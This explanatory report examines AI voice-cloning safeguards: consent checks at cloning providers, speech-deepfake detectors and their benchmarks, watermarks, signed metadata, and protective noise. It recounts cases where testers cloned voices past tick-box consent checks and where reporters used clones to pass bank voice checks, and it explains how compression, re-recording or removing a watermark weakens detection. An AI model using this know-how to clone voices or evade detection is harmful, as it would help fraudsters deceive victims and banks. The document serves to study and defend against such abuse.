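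These precautions are sensible, but no trial seems to have measured how much money they save. Better figures exist for acting quickly after a payment. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $1.16 billion and, working with banks, froze 58 percent of that money. Fideuram, which raised the alarm quickly, got back about 56 percent.

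## What do providers check before they clone a voice?

Code words and return calls rely on the person who answers the phone, but a company that sells voice cloning can act earlier by refusing to clone a voice until it has some evidence that the speaker agreed. Some companies require a recording of the speaker giving consent, while others have accepted only a ticked box.

### Six companies in March 2025

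In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which assessed the checks at Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The non-profit's researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only made them tick a box, or give a similar assurance, that they had the legal right to clone the voice. These four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Descript, which required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI did somewhat better, but Consumer Reports found weaknesses in both.

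Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported in The Register.

Consumer Reports also looked at what the companies did with customers' voice data, such as whether they trained models on it or deleted it on request. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the study's limits: the sample was small, some of the information came from the companies themselves, and not all of them replied. These limits hardly affect the main finding, because one trial is enough to show that a service will clone a voice with no consent check beyond a ticked box. The results for Descript and Resemble AI are harder to interpret, because one failure doesn't show how often a check fails.

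### What a ticked box is worth

A ticked box shows that a user made a promise. If the promise was false, the provider has grounds to close the account. The provider learns nothing about the speaker, who may never find out that the clone exists. Having the user enter the speaker's name and email address adds little unless the provider emails that address and waits for a reply.

Speechify used to accept a name and an email address from software developers who cloned voices through its API, the interface that lets other companies' programs use its service. Speechify's *Voice cloning ethics* called these details a "consent record" and described consent as "enforced by design". The company ended this method on 23 September 2026 and now requires a recording of the speaker. It gave customers less than its usual twelve months' notice because, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning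 consent*, cloning without checking consent was "a safety liability". Speechify promised both before and after the change that nobody could skip consent, so such a promise means little unless the provider also explains what it accepts as proof.

The new rule may not cover everyone who uses Speechify, because the company announced it only for the API. Two months earlier, law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tested its consumer products for Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). They cloned a private individual and a public figure who had not licensed their voice, and found no technical check of consent in either case. In Speechify Studio, they also used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall. The complaint argues only one side, because it is an advocacy document addressed to the Federal Trade Commission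 and state attorneys general. But it describes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and someone should do so now that the API has changed.

### Saying yes out loud

To check spoken consent, software normally transcribes the recording to see whether the speaker said the required words, then compares the voice with the sample that the customer wants to clone.

To clone a voice with Speechify, the customer's program sends the speaker's full name and receives a phrase that works only once and soon expires. The speaker reads it aloud, and the program submits this recording with the voice sample, which should be 10 to 30 seconds long. Speechify checks the words and the voice and keeps the recording as evidence, according to its *Voice cloning consent*. A failed attempt uses up the phrase, so the speaker has to start again with a new one, according to Speechify's *Voice Cloning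 API*.

OpenAI asks for a consent recording and a separate voice sample of up to 60 seconds. In the consent recording, the speaker states that they own the voice and agree to its use in creating a synthetic voice. Microsoft has the speaker state their name and the name of the company that will use the voice. Google also requires a consent recording and a voice sample, according to its *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*.

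ElevenLabs calls its version Voice CAPTCHA. The user reads a newly generated script live, and software compares the voice with the uploaded sample, according to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). The company's professional cloning service requires this check, according to its *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*. ElevenLabs does not state on its election page whether the instant service also requires the check, which matters more there because instant cloning needs much less audio.

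The table shows the rules that these five companies published for their own services, as of December 2026. All five compare the speaker's voice with the sample.

| Service | What the speaker says | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI custom voices | A fixed sentence, available in 16 languages | Eligible customers only, with at most 20 voices from recordings per organisation |
| Microsoft personal voice | A set statement with the speaker's and the company's names | The statement must be in the same language as the voice samples |
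| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | A statement of consent | Not available in some regions through Google AI Studio |
| ElevenLabs professional cloning | A newly generated script, read live | The company blocks the voices of many well-known people |
| Speechify API | A newly generated phrase that works once | Paid plans only, and not available in some regions |

A new phrase ties the recording to one request. A fixed sentence doesn't, although Microsoft's at least ties the consent to one company.

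The regional limits only partly protect speakers because they don't depend on where the target speaker lives. Keverenge reports that Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio in the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois, among other places, perhaps because of local laws. Speechify also applies limits based on where the request comes from. Someone in Ohio could therefore still ask for a copy of a Londoner's voice.

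### Mistakes in both directions

Comparing the voices is a form of speaker verification, so the check will reject some genuine speakers and accept some impostors. At an equal error rate of 1.5 percent, an impostor would have a 1.5 percent chance of passing on each attempt. If the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.015)ᵏ

That is about 4 percent for three attempts and 26 percent for twenty. The true increase would be smaller, because attempts with the same wrong voice aren't independent, but the increase is why providers limit retries. According to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, a customer who fails every attempt has to wait 24 hours or ask support staff for a reset. The company advises customers to make the live recording sound like the uploaded audio, without background noise. Encoders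 respond to noise and tonal balance, so an honest customer with a different microphone may well fail.

The word check can also reject honest people. OpenAI warns that any departure from its script will cause a failure, and the English script has 21 words. If a speech recogniser got 2 percent of words wrong and its errors were independent, it would transcribe all 21 correctly about 65 percent of the time (0.98²¹). In practice, errors tend to cluster, and OpenAI may tolerate small ones. But the recogniser that Singh and colleagues tested on dysarthric speech got 31.6 percent of words wrong before they trained it further. By the same calculation, it would produce a perfect transcript in about one attempt in 3,000.

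Some of the people who could benefit most from voice cloning can't read out a consent statement. Sarah Ezekiel, the artist with motor neurone disease, could not have done so. A provider needs another way to confirm consent from customers like her, such as having a human reviewer check it with them through their speaking device. This costs more than software, and the provider has to design it carefully because a fraudster could claim to be ill.

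### What a genuine yes leaves open

Even a perfect match doesn't show which uses of the voice the speaker agreed to. Gayanne Potter agreed to record for a speech company but says she did not agree to the use of her voice in ScotRail's announcements. She would presumably have passed any of the checks in the table. The wording that OpenAI and Microsoft prescribe doesn't mention a purpose or an end date, so the speaker has to settle both in a contract.

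The recording must also be genuine, and to be sure of this a provider has to be able to detect synthetic speech, which is hard.

The check does not apply to voices made from a written description. OpenAI lets any API customer create one without a consent recording, since there is no speaker to ask. It forbids customers from requesting imitations of a named person, public figure or fictional character. But a description of someone's accent, pitch and raspiness might still produce a voice similar to theirs, and there would be no recording to compare it with.

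### Hugging Face's consent gate

In October 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, published code for a check that other developers can build into their systems. The company's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) calls it a "voice consent gate".

A language model first writes two short sentences. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, to add varied vowels and consonants. The speaker must read both into a microphone, because the system accepts no uploaded files at this stage. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the system compares the transcript with the sentences. If they match, the system allows cloning and the model uses the recording as its reference. The user can then type any text and hear it in the speaker's voice.

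Hugging Face's demonstration uses one recording for both consent and the voice sample, so it doesn't have to check that the person who consented is the person in the sample. The other providers do have to check this, and their software sometimes gets it wrong. The check would also be needed in a variant that Hugging Face suggests, where the speaker agrees to the use of older recordings.

The wording also makes it hard to obtain a sample under a pretext, because someone who has to say "I give my consent" and name a cloning model at least knows what the recording is for. One reader, who works with open-source developers, commented that near strangers had asked him or her for seemingly random voice recordings.

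Hugging Face acknowledges that the gate isn't foolproof and suggests adding checks on where the audio came from and whose voice it contains. More basically, the gate is optional. It helps developers who want to ask for consent, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

### Choosing the customers

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. The company gave it only to a small group of selected partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent, and held back a general release because of the risk of misuse. More than two years later, OpenAI still decides who may clone voices from recordings, and customers have to contact its sales team before they can submit a consent statement.

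Once a provider has approved a customer, it can identify, sue or cut off that customer, but it still knows little about the customer's own users, who may number in the thousands. Speechify's customers can choose to attach a code for the individual user to each request, so that Speechify can block one abuser instead of the whole company. ElevenLabs traces generated audio back to the account that made it. This helps investigators only if the account is linked to a real identity, and an email address alone doesn't provide one.

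Requiring approval for each customer also shuts out individuals who want to clone their own voice but have no company to apply for them. OpenAI's caution didn't stop the technology from spreading, because other developers meanwhile released cloning models that anyone can download.

### Blocking well-known voices

ElevenLabs compares uploaded samples with its No Go Voices collection, which covers public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. The company adds voices to the collection when new elections approach. This block works even if the customer lies about consent, and it addresses cases like the Biden robocall.

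A list of famous voices does not protect most of the people in the previous section whom fraudsters impersonated. No provider would have listed Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, and probably none would have listed the lawyer in the Fideuram case.

A provider can't solve this by adding everybody to the list, because each added voice raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. With 1,000 protected voices, the chance that an innocent customer's sample matches at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The provider can set a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more recordings of the people it wants to protect. ElevenLabs doesn't give the size of its list or its error rates in its description of the safeguard.

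The Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* proposes a register where anyone can state, in a form software can read, whether AI systems may use their identity and on what terms. This is fairer than a list of celebrities, but it works only if providers check the register and can tell whose voice they have received.

### Models that anyone can download

All these checks depend on a company that runs the model and can refuse requests. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, give up that control. Users can run ZONOS3-Mini, F5-TTS or VoxCPM2 on their own machines, and the developer never learns whose voice they copy.

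Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, a model that generates up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it announced that it had removed the code, after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025)). It didn't describe those uses.

The withdrawal mostly ended Microsoft's support for the model, which is still available. Microsoft removed the code from its public repository, but volunteers posted a backup within days. Microsoft's own *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still lists the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A larger version is also available in a form that works with the popular Transformers software library (Bezzam, in *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*).

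Providers can also release a model but make it hard to clone new voices. The *VibeVoice* model card describes a release without the component that turns a new recording into a form the model can use, so users can't readily add their own voices. The model also adds a spoken disclaimer and a watermark to everything it generates. People who only need a good narrator lose very little under these limits, but those who want their own voice back need the missing component.

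The case for full release is strongest in research. Zadorozhnyy and colleagues improved F5-TTS by altering numbers in the middle of its calculations, and Kuzmin and colleagues found users' identities in Moshi's internal layers. Neither team could have done this through a company's website. Outsiders can also repeat a test on the same downloaded model years later, whereas a company may replace the model behind its service at any time.

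This is also a practical concern for people who speak through a clone. Speechify was due to replace the model behind two of its older options on 21 November 2026. The company said customers' requests would still work but the audio would change. Google deletes a stored custom voice after a year without use. Such changes matter less to a podcaster than to someone whose only voice is a clone, who may suddenly sound different because of a supplier's decision. A model on that person's own laptop keeps working without an internet connection, a subscription or the supplier's approval.

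However, the developer of a downloadable model has no way to stop a particular abuser. A provider that discovers a fraudster can close the account and add a check for everyone else the next day, but the developer can do neither. Most of the people at risk never chose to use the model.

How much a new model adds to that risk depends on what is already available. When similar models are free, a new one probably helps fraudsters little, and withdrawing it does little to stop them. But if a model makes cloning much easier, or much better in live conversation, the developer has good reason to restrict access at first.

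### Would fraudsters just go elsewhere?

Strict checks may only send dishonest customers to a competitor or to a free model they can download. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told The Register that open-source software complicates matters but that it is still worth pushing American companies to do better. This seems right, if only because many fraudsters will use the easiest tool. No provider appears to have published data on how many would give up if they faced stricter checks.

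Speechify's change in September 2026 offers a chance to find out, because it has a precise date and applied to all API customers at once. Suppose investigators collected 200 cloned scam recordings in the three months before the change and traced 60 of them to Speechify and 140 to other sources. In the three months after it, they find 15 from Speechify and 170 from elsewhere. Speechify's count has fallen by 45 and the others' has risen by 30, so the displaced share is:

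30 / 45 ≈ 67 percent

The check would have prevented about 15 recordings, a third as many as Speechify's own figures suggest. A provider that reported only its own numbers would make any check look more effective than it was.

In a real study, researchers would need a longer series of counts from before the change, because fraud may rise or fall for other reasons. They would also need to trace recordings from many sources, including downloadable models, which often leave no reliable mark. The effect might take months to appear. Speechify announced in August that it would end the old route, and voices that customers had already cloned kept working, so people could have cloned the voices they wanted before the change.

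Providers could supply part of the evidence themselves by letting outside testers attempt unauthorised clones of volunteers' voices every few months and publishing how often the testers succeed. They could also publish how often the consent check rejects genuine speakers, including those with strong accents or speech disorders. These figures would be more useful than the total number of failed checks, which isn't enough because it includes both impostors and honest people with bad microphones. When police seize a fraudster's computer, they could help by recording which cloning tool the fraudster used.

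## Can a clone be told from a live speaker or traced to its source?

Investigators usually have only a recording, not the fraudster's computer, and a bank clerk on the phone has only the caller's voice. Software can search this audio for unintended traces of synthesis or for a watermark that the generator was designed to add.

### How a detector learns

A detector of generated speech is a classifier. Developers train it on recordings labelled as real or generated until it scores the real ones higher. In most of the strongest detectors, a large speech model such as WavLM extracts features from the recording, and a smaller network condenses them into one score. The detector classifies the recording as generated if the score is below a chosen threshold.

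Developers don't specify what a detection network should look for, so it relies on whatever separates the genuine recordings in its training data from the cloned ones. That may be a faint pattern left by the cloning software, but it may also be a difference in microphones or in the silence around the words. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, names two fundamental difficulties: detectors are used on speech from generators unlike any in their training data, and every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

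### The ASVspoof challenges

Much of what researchers know about these difficulties comes from ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015. The organisers release labelled recordings, teams train detectors on them, and the organisers score the detectors on new recordings. The 2015 contest covered text-to-speech and voice conversion. The 2019 contest, described in *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), also included replayed recordings and drew 63 teams. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the audio in these earlier contests had little noise or compression. The 2021 contest therefore added the effects of transmission and compression.

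The latest contest, ASVspoof 5, uses audiobook recordings that almost 2,000 volunteers made with their own equipment, while earlier contests had about 100 speakers in studio conditions. None of the 16 attacks in the final test appears in the training data, and seven of them are adversarial, meaning somebody altered the generated speech to fool a detector or a speaker verification system.

Earlier contests ranked detectors by equal error rate (EER), which treats both kinds of mistake alike. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, replaced it with a cost:

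cost = β × (share of real speech rejected) + (share of generated speech accepted)

They assumed that one recording in 20 is generated and that accepting a generated recording does ten times as much damage as rejecting a real one. That gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. A detector that rejects 2 percent of real speech and accepts 5 percent of generated speech has a weighted error of 1.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.088. A detector that accepts everything has a weighted error of 1, so any higher value is worse than having no detector.

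Fifty-three teams took part. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, later ran four of the best systems on samples from older contests and on celebrity recordings collected from the internet. The table gives the range of the four EERs.

| Test recordings | Lowest EER (%) | Highest EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3 | 26.6 |
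| ASVspoof 2021, transmitted speech | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed media | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Celebrity recordings | 6.9 | 14.7 |

The systems did worse on synthetic speech from 2015 than on speech from 2024, although the older speech is much cruder. How unfamiliar the speech is seems to matter more than how good it is. For teams that used only the contest's own training data, the hardest attack came from MaryTTS, an old program that joins recorded snippets together.

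The winning system in the category that allowed outside data also had a badly placed threshold. The contest evaluates each system at its best threshold, but a bank has to choose one in advance. The standard threshold, −log 1.9 or about −0.64, assumes that a score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the recording is if the speech is real than if it is generated. This system's scores all lay between 0 and 1, above that threshold, so it would have accepted every clone. Wang and colleagues fixed most of the problem by converting each score y to log(y/(1 − y)), which turns 0.2 into −1.39. A buyer who knows only a detector's EER would not notice such a fault.

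### Codecs and phone lines

Traces of synthesis are often in the fine detail that codecs discard. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) reports that one detector's error score on recordings from the internet rose from 8.28 on the original files to 25.13 after heavy compression with ordinary codecs such as MP3. Light MP3-style compression made no difference, but a neural codec called WavTokenizer raised the score to 43.31.

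Neural codecs cause particular trouble for detectors because many cloning systems contain one, so a real recording that has passed through a codec can carry the same artefacts as a clone. *AUDDT* (2025) found that a widely used type of detector labelled 82 percent of real recordings as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them. Apps for live calls also clean up speech, and *RTCFake* (2026) warns that their noise suppression and echo cancellation often weaken the traces that synthesis leaves. A call app could therefore lead a detector to flag a real speaker as fake or to miss a clone.

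Developers can respond by adding compression, noise and echo to the training recordings, as most of the leading ASVspoof teams did. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) instead looks for features that compression leaves intact, such as the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. A detector that uses only this resonance is stable and easy to explain, but the paper doesn't claim it is accurate enough to use by itself.

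Independent figures for detecting clones on phone calls are still scarce. The testing company Podonos has made phone versions of its 4,524 test clips, including a set that keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz. It had published no results for the phone versions by November 2026, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from a company that sells detectors.

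### Results outside the laboratory

Two 2026 tests used more realistic recordings and reached very different results. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave teams about 50,000 training clips that included speech from 20 generators. The final test had 146,346 clips, with real speech from phones, cars, smart glasses and public collections, and generated speech from systems absent from the training data, including F5-TTS and CosyVoice 3. The score combines precision and recall separately for real and generated speech, then averages the two results. The winning team scored 90.7 percent, and the best detector supplied by the organisers scored 76.7 percent.

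The top five systems caught nearly all the output of most generators. The main exception was BigVGAN, a vocoder (a network that turns a spectrogram into sound), where they caught 73 percent on average. If the organisers used BigVGAN to rebuild real recordings, as they did with vocoders in the training set, those clips kept a real person's timing and pronunciation, and missing them is less worrying than missing a clone. The systems also had trouble with clips played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, catching 83 and 87 percent in two sets.

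The systems made larger errors on real speech. On one public collection of real recordings, the fifth-placed system accepted only 17 percent as genuine, and even the best of the five accepted only 80 percent. About six in seven test clips were generated, so a system could wrongly reject many real clips with little effect on its score. In a call centre, where nearly every caller is real, the same error rate would mean rejecting many genuine callers.

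In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detectors on 24,529 clips posted on seven social media platforms. The clips feature 180 public figures speaking 14 languages. All eleven detectors had equal error rates (EERs) between 40 and 50 percent, where 50 percent is chance. One of them had an EER of 0.15 percent on the 2019 ASVspoof test but 49.4 percent on the social media clips. Retraining the same design on SpoofCeleb, a collection of more natural recordings, reduced its EER on those clips to 27.65 percent.

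These results probably make detection look somewhat worse than it has to be. Two of the eleven detectors also failed on the 2019 test, so something was already wrong with them. Nobody knows for certain which posts were fake, so the team relied on labels in the videos or on statements clearly out of character for the speaker. Results by language were also erratic, and some languages had very few clips. One detector had an EER of 1.4 percent in Hebrew and 80.4 percent in French, so in French it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real speech.

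The detectors in *ML-ITW* were mostly ready-made, while the teams in *AT-ADD* had months to prepare and could check their progress on a sample of the test. A company that keeps retraining its detector on recent generators should therefore do better than the detectors in *ML-ITW* did. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Fit for Purpose?* that paid tools beat free ones on real political deepfakes, though none performed well.

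Cooperation between companies may also help. ElevenLabs supplies speech from its existing and future models to the detection company Reality Defender, which had received more than 295 hours by March 2025, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. This reduces the problem of unseen generators for one large provider, but not for private models that developers don't share.

### Why a matching voice isn't enough

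Speaker verification checks only whether the voice matches, so it works well against other people using their own voices. The system that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 had an EER of 5 percent at telling the right speaker from the wrong one, but much higher rates when the wrong speaker was a clone, as expected, because a good clone also matches. *VIPBench* adds that a bank's system would probably accept even clones that listeners would hear as someone else.

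The system therefore also needs a liveness test, which checks that the speech comes from a person speaking now. Having the caller repeat a random phrase rules out an old recording, but TTS can read any phrase in the customer's voice. Checking for the sound of a loudspeaker fails if the fraudster feeds the clone directly into the phone line. The remaining option is to use a detector of generated speech.

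ASVspoof 5 had a separate contest for systems that check both whether a voice matches the claimed speaker and whether the speech is real. One team took the lower of the two scores, so a caller had to do well on both. Another multiplied the match score by the detector's score raised to the 1,000th power, so a matching voice counted for almost nothing unless the detector was nearly certain that the speech was real. The multiplier is about 0.90 for a detector score of 0.9999, but only 0.00004 for a score of 0.99.

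The organisers scored these systems with a cost that includes all three possible mistakes:

cost = 1.58 × (customers rejected) + 0.16 × (other people accepted) + 0.84 × (clones accepted)

The best system had a cost of 0.07, and the next four had costs between 0.11 and 0.14. A cost of 0.07 could mean rejecting 2 percent of customers while accepting 1 percent of other people and 4 percent of clones (0.032 + 0.002 + 0.034). A bank should expect worse results, because the organisers chose the generators and codecs, and the threshold was again chosen in hindsight to minimise the cost.

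### Voices as passwords

In 2023, two reporters got past voice password checks with clones of their own voices. Joseph Cox of Vice used an ElevenLabs clone and his date of birth to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia used a clone and his customer number to get into his account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service.

Some institutions have kept voice identification. An undated Lloyds Bank page on *Voice ID* still invites customers to register a voiceprint so that they won't need to remember extra security information. *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, March 2026) names the British tax authority HMRC and major retail banks as users of voice identification but gives no fraud figures. These examples don't show how many other institutions have dropped voice checks or added a detector to them.

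A customer of the British bank first direct failed its Voice ID check and blamed his regional accent. The Financial Ombudsman Service rejected his complaint in *DRN-5929733*, which gave him until February 2026 to respond. The ombudsman found no evidence that his accent was the cause and noted that the line had been poor. She also wrote that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". That is no longer true of voices in general, but first direct explained its methods to her in confidence, so it may well use a detector that the public doesn't know about.

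After the voice check rejected the customer, a member of staff tried to verify him with questions. Every voice system needs such an alternative for people with a cold or a bad phone connection. A fraudster can use it too, so even a clone-proof voice check would protect an account only as well as those questions do.

### One clone in 10,000 calls

As with OpenAI's check on its assistant's voice, most alarms are false when real cases are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 95 percent of clones and wrongly flags 1 percent of real callers, and that one call in 10,000 is a clone. The expected numbers of alarms are:

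correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 0.95 of about 101 alarms, or 0.9 percent, would be correct.

Whether the detector is still worth using depends on what the bank does with flagged callers. With clones this rare, the β in the ASVspoof cost rises from 1.9 to (1/10) × 9,999, or about 1,000. If the bank rejects every flagged caller, the cost is 1,000 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 10.05, ten times as high as with no detector. Rejecting them is worthwhile only if accepting a clone does more than about 105 times as much damage as turning away a customer. A transfer of €95 million clearly meets that condition, but a balance enquiry probably doesn't.

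A bank can also respond to an alarm with a milder step, such as calling the customer back on the number in its records. It would make about 100 unnecessary calls for every clone it stopped, which may be acceptable. Running the detector only on calls with risky requests also helps. If one in 200 of those calls were a clone, there would be about two false alarms for each correct one.

### Watermarks

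A watermark avoids much of this guesswork because it is a signal designed to be detected. AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, consists of two networks trained together. One adds a faint signal to the speech. The other receives the marked speech after random distortions, such as noise, filtering and changes of speed, and estimates which parts contain the signal. Training penalises both audible changes and wrong estimates, so the resulting signal is barely noticeable to people but can still be detected after those distortions.

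AudioSeal estimates whether its mark is present at each of the 16,000 measurements in a second of sound, so it can locate a cloned sentence inside a genuine recording. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values. That is enough to identify a model or version, but not to give every user of a popular service their own number.

The message also makes false alarms rarer. If an unmarked recording produced 16 random bits, they would match a given message once in 65,536 tries. In the example above, 9,999 genuine calls would cause about 0.15 false alarms instead of 100. The bits from real recordings won't be quite so random, but the advantage over an ordinary detector is large as long as the clone carries the mark.

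Google has described a method for adding its SynthID watermark to audio, which converts the sound into a spectrogram, adds the mark there and converts it back. Google says that the mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed, and that its Gemini speech models add it to everything they generate.

Developers can easily include MP3 compression when training a watermarking system. Re-recording is harder for a watermark to survive, because the loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone each change the sound, and a traditional phone line then removes the higher frequencies. A neural codec may also discard a watermark that listeners can't hear. People who want to hide a recording's source can also deliberately damage or remove the watermark.

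Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular system marked the audio. It doesn't identify the user or show whether the speaker agreed to be cloned, and it may not show that the speech is synthetic. Meta published the network that adds AudioSeal's watermark, so a politician caught on tape could add the watermark to the genuine recording and call it fake. This is harder with SynthID while Google controls the software that adds its watermark.

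### Signed metadata

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to a file. The software calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the audio, and puts it in the record with statements about the file's origin, such as that an AI model generated it. The software then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. In 2025, ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it was adding these records to its audio, according to Biometric Update.

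A valid signature proves that whoever held the key made these statements about exactly this sound, but the statements can still be false. The record is easy to lose because it is stored beside the sound in the file. Converting the file or uploading it to a platform that strips metadata can remove the record, and a phone call doesn't carry it because no file is sent. Providers can combine the two methods by using the watermark to store a number that leads back to the signed record.

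A recording without a watermark or signature could be genuine or cloned. Most genuine recordings have neither, and anyone who runs a downloadable model can skip the step that adds them. Laws that require labels won't stop fraudsters from leaving them out.

For unmarked audio, researchers are developing source tracing, which tries to identify the generator from traces it accidentally leaves in the recording. Wang and colleagues describe work on naming the system that made a clip and on deciding whether the same system made two clips. Police could use the second method to link separate scam calls. But a correct answer identifies only a program, which thousands of people may use. To find the person, investigators still need a provider's account records.

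### On a call, on a platform and in court

During a call, a detector has only a few seconds of compressed speech to analyze and must give a result before any money is transferred. Most detectors are designed for complete recordings, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out, but the audio of a call arrives piece by piece. False alarms are tolerable if they lead only to a return call. A missed clone may be expensive, and staff who take the absence of an alarm as proof that the caller is genuine would be worse off than with no detector.

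A social media platform has the whole file and more time, and it can look for watermarks and signatures. It also has far more clips to check. Among a million clips of which 1 percent are clones, the detector from the example would correctly flag 9,500 clones and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine clips. Deleting every flagged clip would therefore remove more genuine speech than fake, including recordings by people whose phones clean up their audio. The platform would do better to send the flagged clips to human reviewers, who can look for the original interview or speech.

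A court usually has one disputed recording and months to examine it. A wrong answer in either direction can do serious harm, so a bare verdict of "fake" is of little use. Wang and colleagues note that forensic experts who compare voices already report likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. For an alarm from the same detector, the ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95. Multiplying the odds based on the other evidence by this ratio gives the updated odds that the recording is fake. If the odds were even before the alarm, they become 95 to 1 in favour of a fake. If they were 1 to 9,999, as for a random phone call, they rise only to about 1 to 105.

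The ratio of 95 assumes that the detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of real speech. The best of the five leading systems in *AT-ADD* wrongly flagged 20 percent of the real speech in one collection. If the disputed recording resembled that collection, the ratio would fall to 0.95/0.20, or less than 5. An expert should therefore test the detector on genuine recordings made with the same kind of phone, app and compression as the disputed one, and tell the court how many it wrongly flagged.

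## Can a person's voice be made hard to clone?

People can add faint noise to their recordings before posting them, so that a model copies the wrong voice or learns nothing useful. Developers can also alter a model so that it no longer copies certain people. Both defences act before a clone exists, whereas a watermark on generated audio helps only afterwards, and consent checks and detectors depend on providers, banks and platforms.

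### Protective noise

Because speaker encoders respond to changes that people barely notice, software can search for the small change to a recording that disturbs a cloning model most. The software works out how to adjust the sound so that the clone becomes less like the speaker, makes a slight adjustment and repeats the process. As a formula, the search is:

choose δ to maximise 1 − sim( x₀, G(x + δ, c) ), while H(x + δ, x) ≤ h

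Here x is the recording and δ is the added noise. G is the speech that a cloning model generates from the noisy recording and a script c. The function sim compares this speech with another real recording of the same person, x₀, so 1 − sim is the error in the cloned voice. H estimates how much of the noise a listener would hear, and h is the limit on H.

In *Silence-the-Mimic*, Xu (2026) states the same problem as minimising the similarity. Running a whole cloning model at every step would be slow, so Xu's method only shifts the speaker embedding towards that of a very different person. To limit how much of the change people hear, it relies on masking, in which a sound hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency. After each of 80 steps, it cuts back any change that exceeds the limit for that moment and frequency. Protecting a clip takes one to four seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

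The software used the encoders of certain models to compute the noise, and Xu first tested the noise on those models. Three speaker verification systems rejected 94 to 99 percent of the clones made with FreeVC, but only 43 to 68 percent of those made with TriAAN-VC. ElevenLabs was a harder test because its encoder is secret, and the systems rejected an average of 71.5 percent of its clones. Xu gives no rejection rate for ElevenLabs clones of unprotected recordings, so it is unclear how many of these rejections the noise caused. AntiFake, an older method, reached 81.8 percent, but software rated the sound of its protected recordings at 2.30 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for Xu's.

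### Protection against training

In zero-shot cloning, the noise only has to mislead the model while it processes the clip, but during fine-tuning the model may learn the voice despite the noise. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore reverses the objective, using noise that makes the model's error on the protected recordings as small as possible during training. A model learns by correcting its errors, so it learns little about the voice when there is little to correct. A second part of the objective pulls the model's output towards random noise.

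SafeSpeech, released in April 2025, assumes that the attacker downloads a person's posted recordings, can use any cloning model, and may notice the protective noise and try to remove it. It also assumes that the defender doesn't know which model the attacker will use, and that the attacker has no unprotected recordings of the person.

The team computed the noise with one TTS model, BERT-VITS2, then fine-tuned that model and four others on a single speaker's protected recordings. For BERT-VITS2, speaker similarity fell from 0.604 to 0.204, and the word error rate rose from 24 to nearly 100 percent. For StyleTTS2, which the team had not used to compute the noise, similarity fell from 0.587 to about zero, and the word error rate rose from 24 to 58 percent.

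AntiFake, which was designed to protect against zero-shot cloning, lowered the similarity of BERT-VITS2's output to the real voice almost as far, to 0.254, but only 49 percent of the words were wrong. So designing the noise to disrupt training mainly helped by garbling the speech. Garbling is useful because a fraudster can still use clear speech in the wrong voice to pose as a stranger, such as a bank employee.

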